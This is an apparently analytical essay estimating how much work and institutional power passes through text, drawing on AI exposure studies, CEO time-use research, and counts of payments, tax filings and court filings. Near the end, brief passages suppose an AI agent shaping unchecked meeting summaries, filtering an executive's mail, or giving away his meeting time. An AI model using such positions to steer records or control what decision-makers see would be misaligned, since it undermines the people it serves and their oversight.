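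Remote work is an imperfect proxy for work done through text. It includes telephone calls and video meetings, which involve no writing, so the 34% figure is too high in that respect. It also leaves out text work that must be done on site. For example, an operator in a power company's control room types commands into a text interface, but the company presumably wouldn't allow this from home.

### Asking how much time a model would save

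Eloundou and colleagues' test gets closer to what a language model can do, but it depends on a guess about how much time the model would save. In the version that most later researchers use, GPT-4 made that guess. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), GPT-4 judged that a model alone could halve the time for 13.5% of tasks and that it would need extra software or vision to do so for a further 41.4%.

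Estimates based on the same labels can still differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Eloundou's scale to put the exposure of computer and mathematical occupations at 94%. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Eloundou's work but puts the same group at 74%. The paper gave every occupation in the group equal weight, while Anthropic weighted tasks by the time they take and occupations by how many people work in them. This difference in weighting probably accounts for much of the gap.

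A more serious worry is that a quick judgment about a task overlooks the awkward parts. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to correct this by having a language model play a worker who uses a chatbot. The simulated worker splits a task into steps and estimates how long each takes and how much of that time the chatbot would save. They ran this three times for each task and took the median.

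A restaurant host who takes reservations illustrates the difference. The older method, which rates the task as a whole, predicts that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. The step-by-step method predicts 25% at most, because a chatbot that can only produce text in a window is little help with calling people on the waiting list when a table comes free. The saving would be much larger if the restaurant connected the software to its waiting list and let it send messages.

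Across the economy, Wan and colleagues found that current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. Rating whole tasks instead gave 68.7%. The lower figure is more believable for a chatbot, although no real worker timed the tasks, and the model that played the worker could be wrong about how restaurants operate. That figure is probably too low for agents, which often have the connections that the imaginary host lacked.

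### Checking the output, and checking what people use

Two other groups relied less on prediction. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had language models do the work and asked people with relevant job experience to judge it. They first used GPT-4 to discard tasks on which a model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%. They then collected data on 6,648 of the remaining tasks, most of them only partly textual, and prepared up to two realistic written assignments for each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment. The raters scored the results from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see them, with 7 meaning that the manager could use the work without editing it.

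The models reached that standard 60% of the time. They did at least as well as an average worker in about half of cases and better in 27%. Success fell only slightly on longer assignments, by about 6.6 percentage points when the task took a person ten times as long. The pool includes weak and old models, so 60% understates what the best available models could do even when the study ended. The best models of late 2025 succeeded more than 70% of the time on assignments that take a person an hour and a half, and today's models are a year newer.

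The 60% success rate applies to the written assignments in the study, not to all work. Estimating what share of all work such assignments make up requires other data. The success rate was highest, at 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, and lowest, at just under 50%, in law. The researchers had removed purely physical tasks, so the repair workers were judging things like written instructions and reports.

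Anthropic instead looked at what people ask Claude to do. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if it scores at least 0.5 on Eloundou's scale and appears often enough in work-related traffic. Mouchel and colleagues give the cut-off as 100 observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic. A task that people hand over completely gets full weight, and one they do with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages these weights across each occupation's tasks, according to the time spent on each.

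By this measure, Claude covered 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with the theoretical 94%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had jobs with no coverage. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had any measured use.

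These figures are a lower bound on what AI does, because Anthropic cannot see work done with other companies' models or with specialised products. The entry condition also excludes any task that GPT-4 rated as infeasible for AI in 2023, however often people now give it to Claude, but such tasks made up only 3% of the usage Anthropic observed.

In April 2026, Anthropic also launched a survey and published the first results in June. The survey asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupation and lower than theoretical exposure. People with at least fifteen years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. The sample leans towards enthusiasts because Anthropic excluded infrequent users. It also overrepresents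 computer and mathematical occupations, which made up 30% of respondents but employ 4% of American workers. Still, the survey suggests that the low usage figures understate what people believe they could delegate.

The June report also contains evidence about supervision, which affects the last step of the estimate. When people write a blog post with Claude in a chat window, or in Anthropic's agent product for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product for programmers that works with less guidance, the median session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. Fewer rounds give people fewer chances to notice mistakes, and someone who writes only one prompt has to catch them all at the end.

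The main estimates compare as follows.

| Source | What it counts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs and wages | Could someone do the whole job at home? | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages |
| Epoch AI | Tasks | Could someone do it with a computer and the internet? | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations | Do all five top tasks pass? | 13% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Could a model halve the time? | 13.5% alone, 41.4% more with extra software or vision |
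| Wan and colleagues | Occupations | Would a chatbot save a quarter of the time on half the tasks? | 46.6% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Attempts at written assignments | Would a manager accept the work unedited? | 60% |
| Anthropic | Time in computer and mathematical jobs | Do people use Claude for it at work? | 33% |

These results are broadly compatible, though averaging them would be meaningless. A person at a computer could do about a third of the tasks in the American economy, models produce acceptable work on most written assignments, and people have so far handed over much less work to models than they could.

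### The half point for missing software

Ratings disagree most about tasks in the middle of Eloundou's scale, which a model could speed up if it had extra software. Mouchel and colleagues had seven recent models rate every task again. They gave the models news and research on what AI can currently do and told them to find the step that takes up most of the task's time. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in the middle classes, while the newer models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

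The researchers then tried values other than 0.5 for tasks in the middle and recalculated how many Americans, out of roughly 131 million, work in occupations that score above one half. The last column uses a version of their index adjusted to fit Anthropic's usage data.

| Credit for tasks in the middle | Exposed workers, GPT-4's 2023 labels | Exposed workers, adjusted 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
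| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

On the 2023 labels, the exposed share of the workforce ranges from 4% to 57% depending on the credit chosen, without any change in what AI can do. Whether the new index gives a higher or lower count than the old one also depends on the credit. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the choice is normative and that no data can settle it, so anyone who uses such an index to set policy should report the results under several values.

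For an economy-wide index they are right, but for one agent in one company, much of this becomes a question of fact. The newer models put a task in the middle if the agent would need special AI software, a deeper connection to the company's systems, access to its internal data, or the ability to interpret images. The system connection and the data are matters of access, which is the third step of the estimate. An agent with no account in the loan system should get no credit for analysing applicants' finances, while one with the loan officer's login should get close to full credit. In the invented example, the officer's exposure would be 0.18 without the account and 0.50 with the login.

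The labels therefore give a rough idea of how much depends on access. By GPT-4's 2023 labels, about a quarter of the tasks with any exposure need nothing beyond the model itself. For six of the seven newer models, the proportion is above a third. This may be partly because Mouchel and colleagues told these models to assume an assistant that can already use a web browser and ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. Some of the software that counted as missing in 2023 is now standard.

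The revised scores for particular occupations also show that producing text is different from doing a job through text. Court reporters, who turn speech into a written record, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Almost everything they produce is text, but they have to produce it live, in a room with other people. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 because much of their work begins and ends with documents.

### Authorising a drug refill

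The database includes the task of authorising drug refills and providing prescription information to pharmacies. This task scores 1, the maximum, on Eloundou's scale. Anthropic agrees that a language model could in theory speed it up, but had not observed Claude doing it.

The task combines two acts. Giving a pharmacy information about a prescription is ordinary correspondence. Authorising the refill is operative text, because the pharmacist hands over the drug on the strength of it, and it has to come from someone with the right to prescribe. A model could read the patient's record, check when the last supply should run out and draft the authorisation, which may well be most of the work. Without a prescriber's credential, though, the draft can't get the patient a refill. If the practice gave the same model a doctor's login, the model could presumably authorise refills itself. The exposure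 score is 1 with or without the login, because the test measures only time.

Anthropic lists several reasons why people might not use AI for a task it could do, including legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result. It does not establish which of these applies to refills. A task's absence from Claude's traffic is weak evidence that a rule forbids it. People may not have tried using AI for it, or they may use something else, such as an AI tool built into a clinic's records system, which Anthropic would not see.

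Wan and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are common. They predicted substantial time savings on 7,159 tasks, and 79% of those had little or no Claude use. On other tasks, they found that physical work was the most common reason a chatbot would not save time. Other frequent reasons were real-time monitoring or conversation, privacy rules, and proprietary systems. A language model cannot do the physical work, but an employer can remove the last two obstacles without a better model, by changing its rules and issuing an account.

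### What exposure leaves out about power

These measures count tasks, hours, jobs or wages, but not how the work affects other people. Wages come closest to measuring that. Dingel and Neiman's remote jobs pay more than average, and on the 2023 labels the best-paid fifth of American workers had an average exposure of about 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth, according to Mouchel and colleagues. If higher pay went with more power, text would account for a larger share of power than of work. But pay is a crude guide to power, because a well-paid programmer may decide very little about other people's lives, while a benefits clerk on a modest salary decides whether a family can pay its rent this month.

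Workers also answer a more direct question in the Department of Labor's survey, about what results their decisions usually have for other people or for their employer's image, reputation or finances. Virginia Career VIEW's *Correspondence Clerks* reproduces the question. We can therefore compare how much people write with how much effect they think their decisions have. Loan officers and the dispatchers who route electricity through the grid make a useful pair, because both can do great damage from a desk. The figures for the dispatchers come from O\*NET's *Power Distributors and Dispatchers*.

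| Survey answer | Loan officers | Power dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Use email every day | 100% | 80% |
| Write letters and memos every day | 44% | Not among the listed conditions |
| Talk on the telephone every day | 100% | 100% |
| Have face-to-face discussions every day | 94% | 73% |
| Decisions have "very important results" | 59% | 75% |
| Most common answer on the consequence of an error | "Serious" (35%) | "Extremely serious" (80%) |

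The dispatchers use email less than the loan officers but are more likely to say that their decisions matter. Counting messages would therefore rank the two jobs in the wrong order, at least by the workers' own account. It would also miss the power that dispatchers exercise by operating equipment through control software and by preparing switching orders, which isolate part of the grid so that crews can work on it. One switching order could matter more than a year of their email, but the survey measures only how often people use email, not what effect a message has.

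Every loan officer and dispatcher in the survey also uses the telephone daily, and most have daily discussions in person. An agent limited to text would therefore miss part of what these people know when they decide. They do not necessarily make their decisions by talking, since a loan officer may talk with an applicant in the morning and approve the loan on a screen in the afternoon. Chief executives spend much of their day in conversation, so they would presumably be even harder to replace with an agent that only reads and writes.

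Police work shows that an exposure score can miss how much power a task carries. A language model could speed up a patrol officer's arrest report, so the score would count the minutes spent writing it. It would rightly exclude the arrest itself, which somebody has to make in person. The arrest takes away a person's liberty, and the report may help decide whether they get it back. The same two minutes of typing can therefore carry very different amounts of power, depending on what a prosecutor does with the report.

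The survey's measure of impact also has weaknesses. Correspondence clerks, who draft replies to letters and emails, score 80 out of 100 for the impact of their decisions. The more likely explanation is that people judge importance by the standards of their own workplace, so a clerk and a grid dispatcher can give similar answers about decisions that differ greatly in scale. It is also possible that the clerks' letters matter more than outsiders assume.

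The samples can also be small. O\*NET's *Work Context* explains the data with an example in which 17 people answered for one occupation. About 65% of them chose a particular answer, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 86%. If the samples for loan officers and dispatchers are similarly small, the gap between 59% and 75% could be due to chance. The gap on errors is harder to attribute to chance, and it is to be expected because a dispatcher's error can black out a city.

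Managers' use of Claude suggests another way in which exposure and power can differ. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude for things other than managing, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. So the people with the most authority in an organisation can use AI heavily while still making their own decisions, at least for now. They may still rely on a summary Claude wrote when they decide, and a task classifier would not record that as management.

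Weighting by employment almost completely hides the most consequential jobs. In 2024 the United States had 301,400 loan officers and 9,300 power dispatchers, so a national average gives loan officers 32 times as much weight. If an AI agent took over the work of every power dispatcher, the share of American jobs that AI performs would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

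## Time-use studies: how much executives and officials decide by talking

Loan officers and power dispatchers work within limits set by more senior people, who spend much more of the day talking than writing. This is the strongest evidence against the view that institutional power is exercised mainly through text. Researchers have recorded how executives use their time since at least 1951, when Sune Carlson published a study based on managers' diaries. These records leave little doubt that conversation fills most of the working week, but they are much weaker evidence of what it accomplishes.

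### Following chief executives through the week

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg spent a week watching the chief executive of each of five American organisations: a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a consumer goods manufacturer and a technology company. He noted the length and purpose of every contact. In *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), he argued against relying on diaries, because managers are too busy to fill them in properly and the forms record whom a manager met but not what they discussed.

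The five executives spent 59% of their 202 working hours in scheduled meetings, 10% in unscheduled meetings, 6% on telephone calls and 3% walking around the premises. The remaining 22% was desk work, which included scheduling and dealing with a secretary as well as mail. They received 659 pieces of mail and sent 231, only 25 of them on their own initiative. Five people are a tiny sample, but *Mintzberg was Right!* reports that a replication with four more top managers supported Mintzberg's findings in all important respects.

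In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria tracked 27 chief executives for three months each. Their companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion. The executives' assistants coded every 15 minutes, day and night, and regularly checked the coding with the executives. This produced nearly 60,000 hours of data, including sleep and weekends. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week, so only about 22,000 of those hours were work.

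Face-to-face conversation took 61% of the working time and electronic communication 24%. The other 15% went to telephone calls and written correspondence. Porter and Nohria do not separate these two, so reading and writing messages took at most 39%. All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, and new chief executives may need more meetings than experienced ones.

Two diary studies cover more people for less time. For *What Do CEOs Do?* (2011), Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues had assistants at 94 leading Italian companies record the chief executive's activities for one week in early 2007. For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues then studied 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their interviewers telephoned the executive or an assistant every day for a week.

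| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintzberg | 5 executives, one week each | Researcher watched | 78% of time in meetings, calls and tours |
| Porter and Nohria | 27 executives, 13 weeks each | Assistants coded quarter-hours | 61% face to face |
| Bandiera and colleagues, Italy | 94 executives, one week each | Assistants kept diaries | 85% with other people |
| Bandiera and colleagues, six countries | 1,114 executives, one week each | Daily telephone interviews | 70% interacting, including by email |

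In their diaries, both of Bandiera's teams recorded details only for activities that lasted about 15 minutes or more. Executives can approve a budget or sign a contract in seconds, so the diaries would miss most of the moments when they make a decision official.

Time spent in meetings also varies widely between executives. In the six-country study, executives at the bottom quartile spent just over 40% of their time in meetings, and those at the top quartile spent 65%. The researchers compared executives who mostly met one person at a time, often from production or a supplier, with those who brought together senior people from several departments. A shift of one standard deviation towards the second style was associated with about 7% more sales from the same labour and capital. It took around three years for a new chief executive to make a difference.

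That is some evidence that executives' conversations matter, but both types of executive talk all day, so the comparison cannot show that talking works better than writing. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of what executives do from the effects of traits such as charisma.

Much of the talk is not obviously about decisions. Mintzberg classified 21% of conversation time (about a sixth of all hours worked) as strategy or negotiation, and 40% as sharing and reviewing information. He warned that these categories capture only the overt purpose of a meeting, so a sixth is probably too low for the time spent deciding. For example, a subordinate who shows the boss a new layout may really be seeking permission, so that the boss cannot object later.

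### Why people talk over ambiguous matters

The best-known explanation for all this talking is media richness theory. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish two problems that managers face. Uncertainty is a lack of information. If clerks keep resigning, for example, managers can survey them to find out why. Equivocality means that people interpret a situation in conflicting ways and may not agree on what to ask. The decision to buy another company is often equivocal, because no data can settle whether the two firms would fit together.

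A report can reduce uncertainty, but managers resolve equivocality by exchanging opinions until they share an interpretation. They therefore need a rich medium, which Daft and Lengel define as one that can change people's understanding quickly. Their ranking puts face-to-face conversation first, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and tables of numbers. In person, people can correct a misunderstanding at once and can read tone of voice and body language.

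The theory predicts that an agent limited to text would do well with routine questions and badly with the ambiguous ones that reach the top of an organisation. The evidence for it is mixed. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Relationship Between Media Richness and Managerial Information*, Lengel and Daft found that managers tended to prefer oral media for harder matters and written media for simple ones. This shows which media managers preferred, but they might have decided the harder matters just as well in writing.

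Media richness theory has less support from experiments on performance. Kinney and Watson (1992), in *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication*, had pairs of people work on clear and ambiguous tasks in person, by telephone or by typing to each other, and the results did not support the theory. *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media* describes a similar experiment with typed and video communication. Participants noticed that some media were richer, but using a richer medium for an ambiguous task improved neither the quality nor the speed of their decisions.

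Even people's preferences do not always fit the theory. El-Shinnawy and Markus (1992), in *Media Richness Theory and New Electronic Communication Media*, studied a company whose employees had both email and voice mail. The theory ranks voice mail higher because it carries tone of voice, but employees did not prefer it for ambiguous matters. However, neither medium allows an immediate reply, which may be what people value most in conversation. *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness*, a field study across several organisations, found modest support for the theory, depending on the data and the method of analysis.

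*Rethinking Media Richness* (Dennis and Valacich, 1999) proposed replacing media richness theory with the idea that the right medium depends on the group's communication process and changes as its members get to know one another. *Beyond Media Richness* names two such processes, conveying information and converging on a shared view, and reports preliminary support from a laboratory experiment. Most tasks need both processes. For example, board members might read a proposal separately and then argue about it together.

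The experiments weaken the claim that text is inherently unfit for difficult decisions, although two people solving an assigned problem are in a very different situation from a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Executives may talk because they want privacy, or because they trust people they have met. If so, a text-only agent's disadvantage comes largely from habit and could shrink as habits change.

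### What 270 messages a day amount to

Message counts seem to point to a larger role for text. In Microsoft's data on users of its office software up to February 2025, the average worker received 117 emails a day and 153 messages on Teams, its chat and meeting program. Over an eight-hour day, that would be a message about every 107 seconds. The data exclude customers in education and the European Union, and they cover office workers in general, most of whom have no management role.

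Like the survey answers on how often people use email, the count is very weak evidence of influence. People skim most of the emails in under a minute. The count also measures messages received, so a parking announcement sent to 1,000 employees adds 1,000 to the total, while a finance director's one-line approval of a factory adds one. Emails to more than 20 recipients rose by 7% in a year and one-to-one threads fell by 5%, so the total can rise even as people act on fewer messages.

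Porter and Nohria observed that chief executives are endlessly copied on emails about matters that don't need to involve them. A large inbox shows that many people want the executive to know something, or want proof that they told the executive.

### Ministers and their papers

Time-use research on governments has mostly covered senior officials rather than the politicians they advise. *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive* applied Mintzberg's method to six heads of New Zealand government agencies. Mintzberg later observed 29 managers, nine of them in government. *29 Days of Managing* (2009) lists a Canadian deputy minister, the top civil servant in a department, among the senior managers.

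Ministers and presidents commonly make important decisions based on written advice. Officials write a submission or memo that sets out the problem, some options and a recommendation. The minister approves the recommendation, rejects it or calls a meeting. Whoever writes the paper has considerable power, because a busy minister usually chooses from the options it lists.

The rate at which ministers accept written recommendations is a poor measure of the recommendations' influence, because officials often sound out a minister's advisers first and then recommend what they expect the minister to accept. An approval rate of 95% could reflect persuasive drafting or a conversation the week before. To separate the two, a researcher would need the drafts from before and after the conversation, along with similar cases in which nobody had one. Any figure for how far oral advice changes ministers' decisions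 is guesswork without such comparisons.

The limited evidence suggests that decisions are often made before the document is written, as Hull found among senior officials. The dispute over Biden's clemency grants shows that the decision itself can leave little trace.

### Where a decision forms and where it takes effect

Mintzberg illustrates his method with the morning of a composite executive, Mr M., who gets through seven pieces of mail in under twenty minutes. One is a request for federal money from his head of research, which needs his signature before it can go to Washington. He signs it without reading it. Later he telephones a colleague who is negotiating in Los Angeles. The other side wants thirteen million, and Mr M. tells his colleague to offer no more than ten but to be ready to settle for twelve.

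Mr M. exercised judgment on the call but not on the form. But the call does not move any money. The two sides will presumably need a contract and then a payment order, whereas the funding request can go to Washington as soon as he signs it. Both actions take effect through text, even though he decided one of them by talking.

The time studies are mostly compatible with the view that institutions act through writing. Hours of conversation show where people form decisions, while the first row of the estimate covers what makes those decisions effective. An executive who spends 61% of the week in face-to-face conversation could still run a company in which nearly every large payment depends on a document. Daft and Lengel describe the same sequence for company rules, which managers write down only after talking through their disagreements.

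Some talk takes effect directly. If Mr M. tells a foreman to stop a machine, the foreman stops it without any paperwork. None of these studies counts spoken orders like this, so the first row is less certain, and we don't know how much to subtract from it. Such orders are probably more common within organisations than between them, because a bank or a court usually wants a record.

The time studies also cover only the top of the hierarchy. Porter and Nohria write that chief executives cannot make or even ratify most decisions directly, and can overturn only a limited number of the decisions brought to them for approval. According to the OpenStax textbook chapter *What Do Managers Do?*, managers in general also spend about two-thirds to three-quarters of their time talking. But a clerk who applies a rule to 200 invoices may not need to discuss any of them.

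### Remote meetings and transcripts

All four studies of executives' hours predate the pandemic, so the share of time spent face to face may have fallen since. Nearly a third of meetings in Microsoft's data now include people in different time zones, up eight percentage points since 2021, and most of those people presumably meet through software. Meeting software can transcribe and summarise what people say, so an agent can search conversations that would once have gone unrecorded.

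Reading a transcript would help an agent understand what the people in charge want, though it is different from taking part. An agent that writes the summary could also gain some power over the record, because if nobody checks the summary, it may determine what the participants later believe they agreed.

It is unclear how much talk has moved into text this way. Microsoft reports that 57% of meetings are calls without a calendar invitation, though this figure seems to describe the 20% of its users who meet most. An agent that can see only the calendar will not know such a call happened unless somebody records it. People can also switch off the transcript when the subject becomes sensitive, and they are likely to keep the most consequential conversations off the record.

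### Writing to people who decide in a room

However persuasive AI writing proves in experiments, an agent that can only write to decision-makers can't persuade them unless they read its messages. Porter and Nohria recommend that a capable assistant filter the chief executive's messages and delegate many of them before the executive sees them.

If a message gets through, it can start a conversation that its sender does not attend. The 27 chief executives spent about 36% of their time reacting to events, so a credible report of a problem could easily cause a meeting. It is harder for the sender to control the outcome. In Mr M.'s morning mail, the head of the Antwerp office complains that the treasurer will not release money for an anniversary celebration. Mr M. calls in the treasurer, listens to his side for half an hour, and then writes to Antwerp that he cannot interfere, without giving Antwerp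 a chance to answer what the treasurer said.

An agent has better prospects of influencing a decision before or after the meeting than during it. Beforehand, it could write the briefing and choose which options to include. Afterwards, it could draft the contract or enter the payment. Participants might notice a change to what they agreed, but only if they read the document, and Mr M. signed one that he had not read. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) predicts that agents will take on more of the execution while people direct the work and make the decisions. Microsoft sells such agents, so it has an interest in that forecast. If the forecast is right, agents will handle much of the text that puts into effect what people decide in conversation.

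The assistant's job would give an agent the most leverage. Bandiera and colleagues' Italian study quotes an assistant who worked for Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, for more than fourteen years and listed "filtering system, and fact checker" among her roles. Porter and Nohria found that chief executives scheduled 75% of their time in advance, and describe assistants as the people who judge each meeting request. An assistant can do all of this work through email and a calendar. An agent doing it for Mr M. could have kept the Antwerp letter from reaching him, or given the treasurer's half-hour to somebody else.

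## Administrative counts: payments, filings and orders carried out in writing

Executives may settle things in conversation, but banks, tax offices and courts generally require the result in writing, and they count what they receive. They compile these counts to bill customers or report to legislatures, not to measure power. The counts are still the closest thing we have to a tally of the texts that institutions act on, and the rules for payments, filings and orders show what else an institution requires before it acts.

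### Money that moves by message

Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's system for large, urgent transfers between American banks. In 2024 banks made about 210 million transfers over it, worth an average of $4.5 trillion a day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight*. By July 2025 the Federal Reserve put the daily value above $4.7 trillion. Long before computers, operators sent these written orders by telegraph, and the Federal Reserve counted 2 million transfers in 1953.

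Most wages, bills and supplier payments go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a cheaper network that handles payments in batches. Nacha (2026), which writes the network's rules, counted 35.2 billion payments in 2025. The table below also uses the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Securities Service* (2026) for transfers of government bonds and similar securities, and its *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) for instant payments. The yearly value for Fedwire assumes about 250 business days.

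| System | Year | Number | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire, money | 2024 | 210 million | About $1,100 trillion | $5.4 million |
| Fedwire, securities | 2025 | 32 million | $659 trillion | $20.6 million |
| ACH | 2025 | 35.2 billion | $93 trillion | $2,600 |
| FedNow | 2025 | 8.4 million | $853 billion | $101,000 |

Fedwire moves as much money in four weeks as ACH does in a year, with a tiny fraction of the messages. Its annual total can reach nearly forty times US GDP because banks lend each other the same money overnight and return it the next day. The total therefore overstates how much is being decided, though a single wrong transfer can still be enormous.

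The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services* describes transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". Only institutions with an account at a Federal Reserve Bank can send them, so an agent would have to work through a bank's systems or a customer's login. Many banks and companies also require a second employee to release a large transfer.

Unlike the pump purchase, more than half of ACH payments begin with a message from the recipient. In 2025, 19.6 billion were debits, in which the business that wants the money writes the instruction, relying on permission the payer gave earlier. The other 15.6 billion were credits, in which the payer sends the money. Under Nacha's rules, a consumer's bank can generally return an unauthorized debit for 60 days, but a company usually has only two banking days to object.

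Banks mostly send each other cross-border instructions through Swift, a messaging network. Its main service carried 13.4 billion messages in 2024, about 53 million a day, and Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports double-digit growth in 2025. These figures can't go in the table because many of the messages concern securities or confirm something that has already happened, and because Swift holds no money itself; the banks at either end change the balances.

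FinanzNachrichten's *Spotlight on Speed* (2026) reports that half of the transactions on Swift now reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds. But on average, 80% of a payment's journey time comes after it leaves Swift's network, and Swift attributes the delays to currency and risk controls, reporting requirements, closed payment systems and manual work. This delay is the best chance to stop a bad cross-border payment. Swift and the G20 governments are trying to shorten it because customers dislike waiting.

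Card payments make it hard to express all this as a share. According to the Federal Reserve, Americans made 236.6 billion noncash payments by card, ACH and check in 2024, most of them by card. Tapping a card sends a message between machines, but the customer writes nothing and has to be in the shop. An agent with a stored card number can pay online by filling in a form. Whether card payments belong in the first row of the estimate therefore depends on whether they are made online or in a shop.

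### Returns, forms and letters

The IRS, the US tax authority, received 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal 2025. Taxpayers filed 82.6% of them electronically, including 93.7% of individual returns, according to the IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued*. A return partly determines what is owed, because the IRS ordinarily accepts the taxpayer's own figures as the tax due and pays refunds based on them. That year it sent individuals 116.9 million refunds worth $516.4 billion. People typically sign an electronic return by entering a PIN and prove who they are with a figure from the previous year's return, so the identity check is also done through text.

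The IRS closed 497,621 audits in the same year, or one for about every 545 filings. Those audits mostly concerned earlier years, and software screens returns before refunds go out, so the ratio understates how much the IRS checks. But it suggests that a human examiner will probably never review a plausible return.

Paper accounts for 6% of individual returns but 72% of the cost of processing them, according to *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing*, a summary of work by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. This gives the IRS a strong incentive to eliminate paper, along with the jobs of the clerks who still handle each return.

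The Office of Management and Budget's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024) estimates that the public spent 10.5 billion hours on federal forms in fiscal 2023, equivalent to about five million full-time jobs. This is the broadest official figure on writing. Treasury forms, mostly for taxes, made up 63% of the hours. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) gives a newer figure of 11.6 billion hours, based on a company's analysis of the same office's data.

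These hours are a poor measure of power because they include time spent gathering records and reading instructions, and because many of the forms only supply information. The estimates can also change even if people do the same work. The securities regulator's total rose by 26% in 2023, almost entirely because of adjustments to earlier estimates. Auditors at GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the estimate for one form was more than 12 million hours too high and that reviewers had missed the error.

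The *State of digital government review* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 47% of central government services and 45% of health services had no digital pathway. The tax authority takes about 100,000 calls a day, the driver licensing agency handles 45,000 letters, and the environment department has more than 500 services that use paper forms. Estonia, by contrast, offers 99% of its services online.

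The 47% understates how much of Whitehall's work a text-only agent could reach. It is a share of services, so a rare permit counts as much as a driving licence. The licensing agency that receives all those letters also reports 95 million digital transactions. Letters and paper forms are writing too, and an agent could have a printing firm post them, so the main obstacles are telephone calls and visits to a counter.

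The review also describes services with a "digital veneer", where a modern web page hides manual work. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several older systems. Connecting the web page directly to those systems would save money and caseworkers' time, but a person would no longer see each application.

### Courts and registers

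Lawyers in American federal courts must file electronically unless a judge excuses them. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing made through a lawyer's account, with the lawyer's authorization and name on the signature block, counts as signed. People without lawyers generally need the court's permission to file this way, and companies cannot appear without a lawyer. The main credential for filing is therefore a licence to practise law, which lawyers use day to day by logging in to their accounts.

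A bankruptcy petition takes effect as soon as it is filed, while most court filings are only arguments. Before any judge reads it, the petition triggers an automatic stay, which forbids most creditors from collecting debts, foreclosing on a house or repossessing a car. Individuals and businesses filed about 517,000 bankruptcy cases in 2024. An agent with a bankruptcy lawyer's login could probably halt a foreclosure auction within minutes, but it could not complete the case alone. Individual debtors must normally take credit counselling before they file, then answer a trustee's questions under oath before the court clears their debts. Congress also limited repeat use of the stay, which usually lapses after 30 days if a court dismissed an earlier case by the same debtor within the past year.

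Mistakes in a register can be even harder to undo. In October 2008 General Motors was paying off a financing arrangement worth about $300 million, and its law firm drew up the forms to release the lenders' claims on the property involved. The firm mistakenly included a form for an unrelated $1.5 billion loan. JPMorgan, which acted for both sets of lenders,Qapproved the package without noticing, as did its own lawyers, and the form went to the Delaware register. General Motors went bankrupt the next year. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the release was effective because JPMorgan had authorized the filing, even though nobody there had meant to give up that claim. The lenders lost most of their security through a one-page form that the registrar had no reason to query.

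Until recently, Companies House, Britain's company register, accepted almost any filing and did not verify who was behind the companies it registered. It registered about 891,000 companies in the year to March 2024. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company with the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director to show how easy it was. The authorities prosecuted him. Parliament changed the law in 2023, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, for example by scanning their face and passport with a phone. A text-only agent can't do such a scan, but each verified person then receives a code to quote in filings, and an agent that has the code can do the rest.

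Land is harder to transfer through text alone. In England and Wales, the buyer of a registered house becomes its legal owner only when the Land Registry records the change. The registry accepts electronic signatures on the transfer, but a witness must ordinarily be physically present while the seller signs. American counties generally require a notary to confirm who signed a deed. Most states now allow notaries to do this by video, but the signer must still appear on camera.

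### Ten acts and what else they need

The payment and tax figures below appeared earlier. The rest come from the organizations that compile them: the federal courts, Companies House, the National Association of Realtors, Princeton's Eviction Lab, the workplace safety and citizenship agencies, and the FBI. A "yes" applies only if the sender has the right account.

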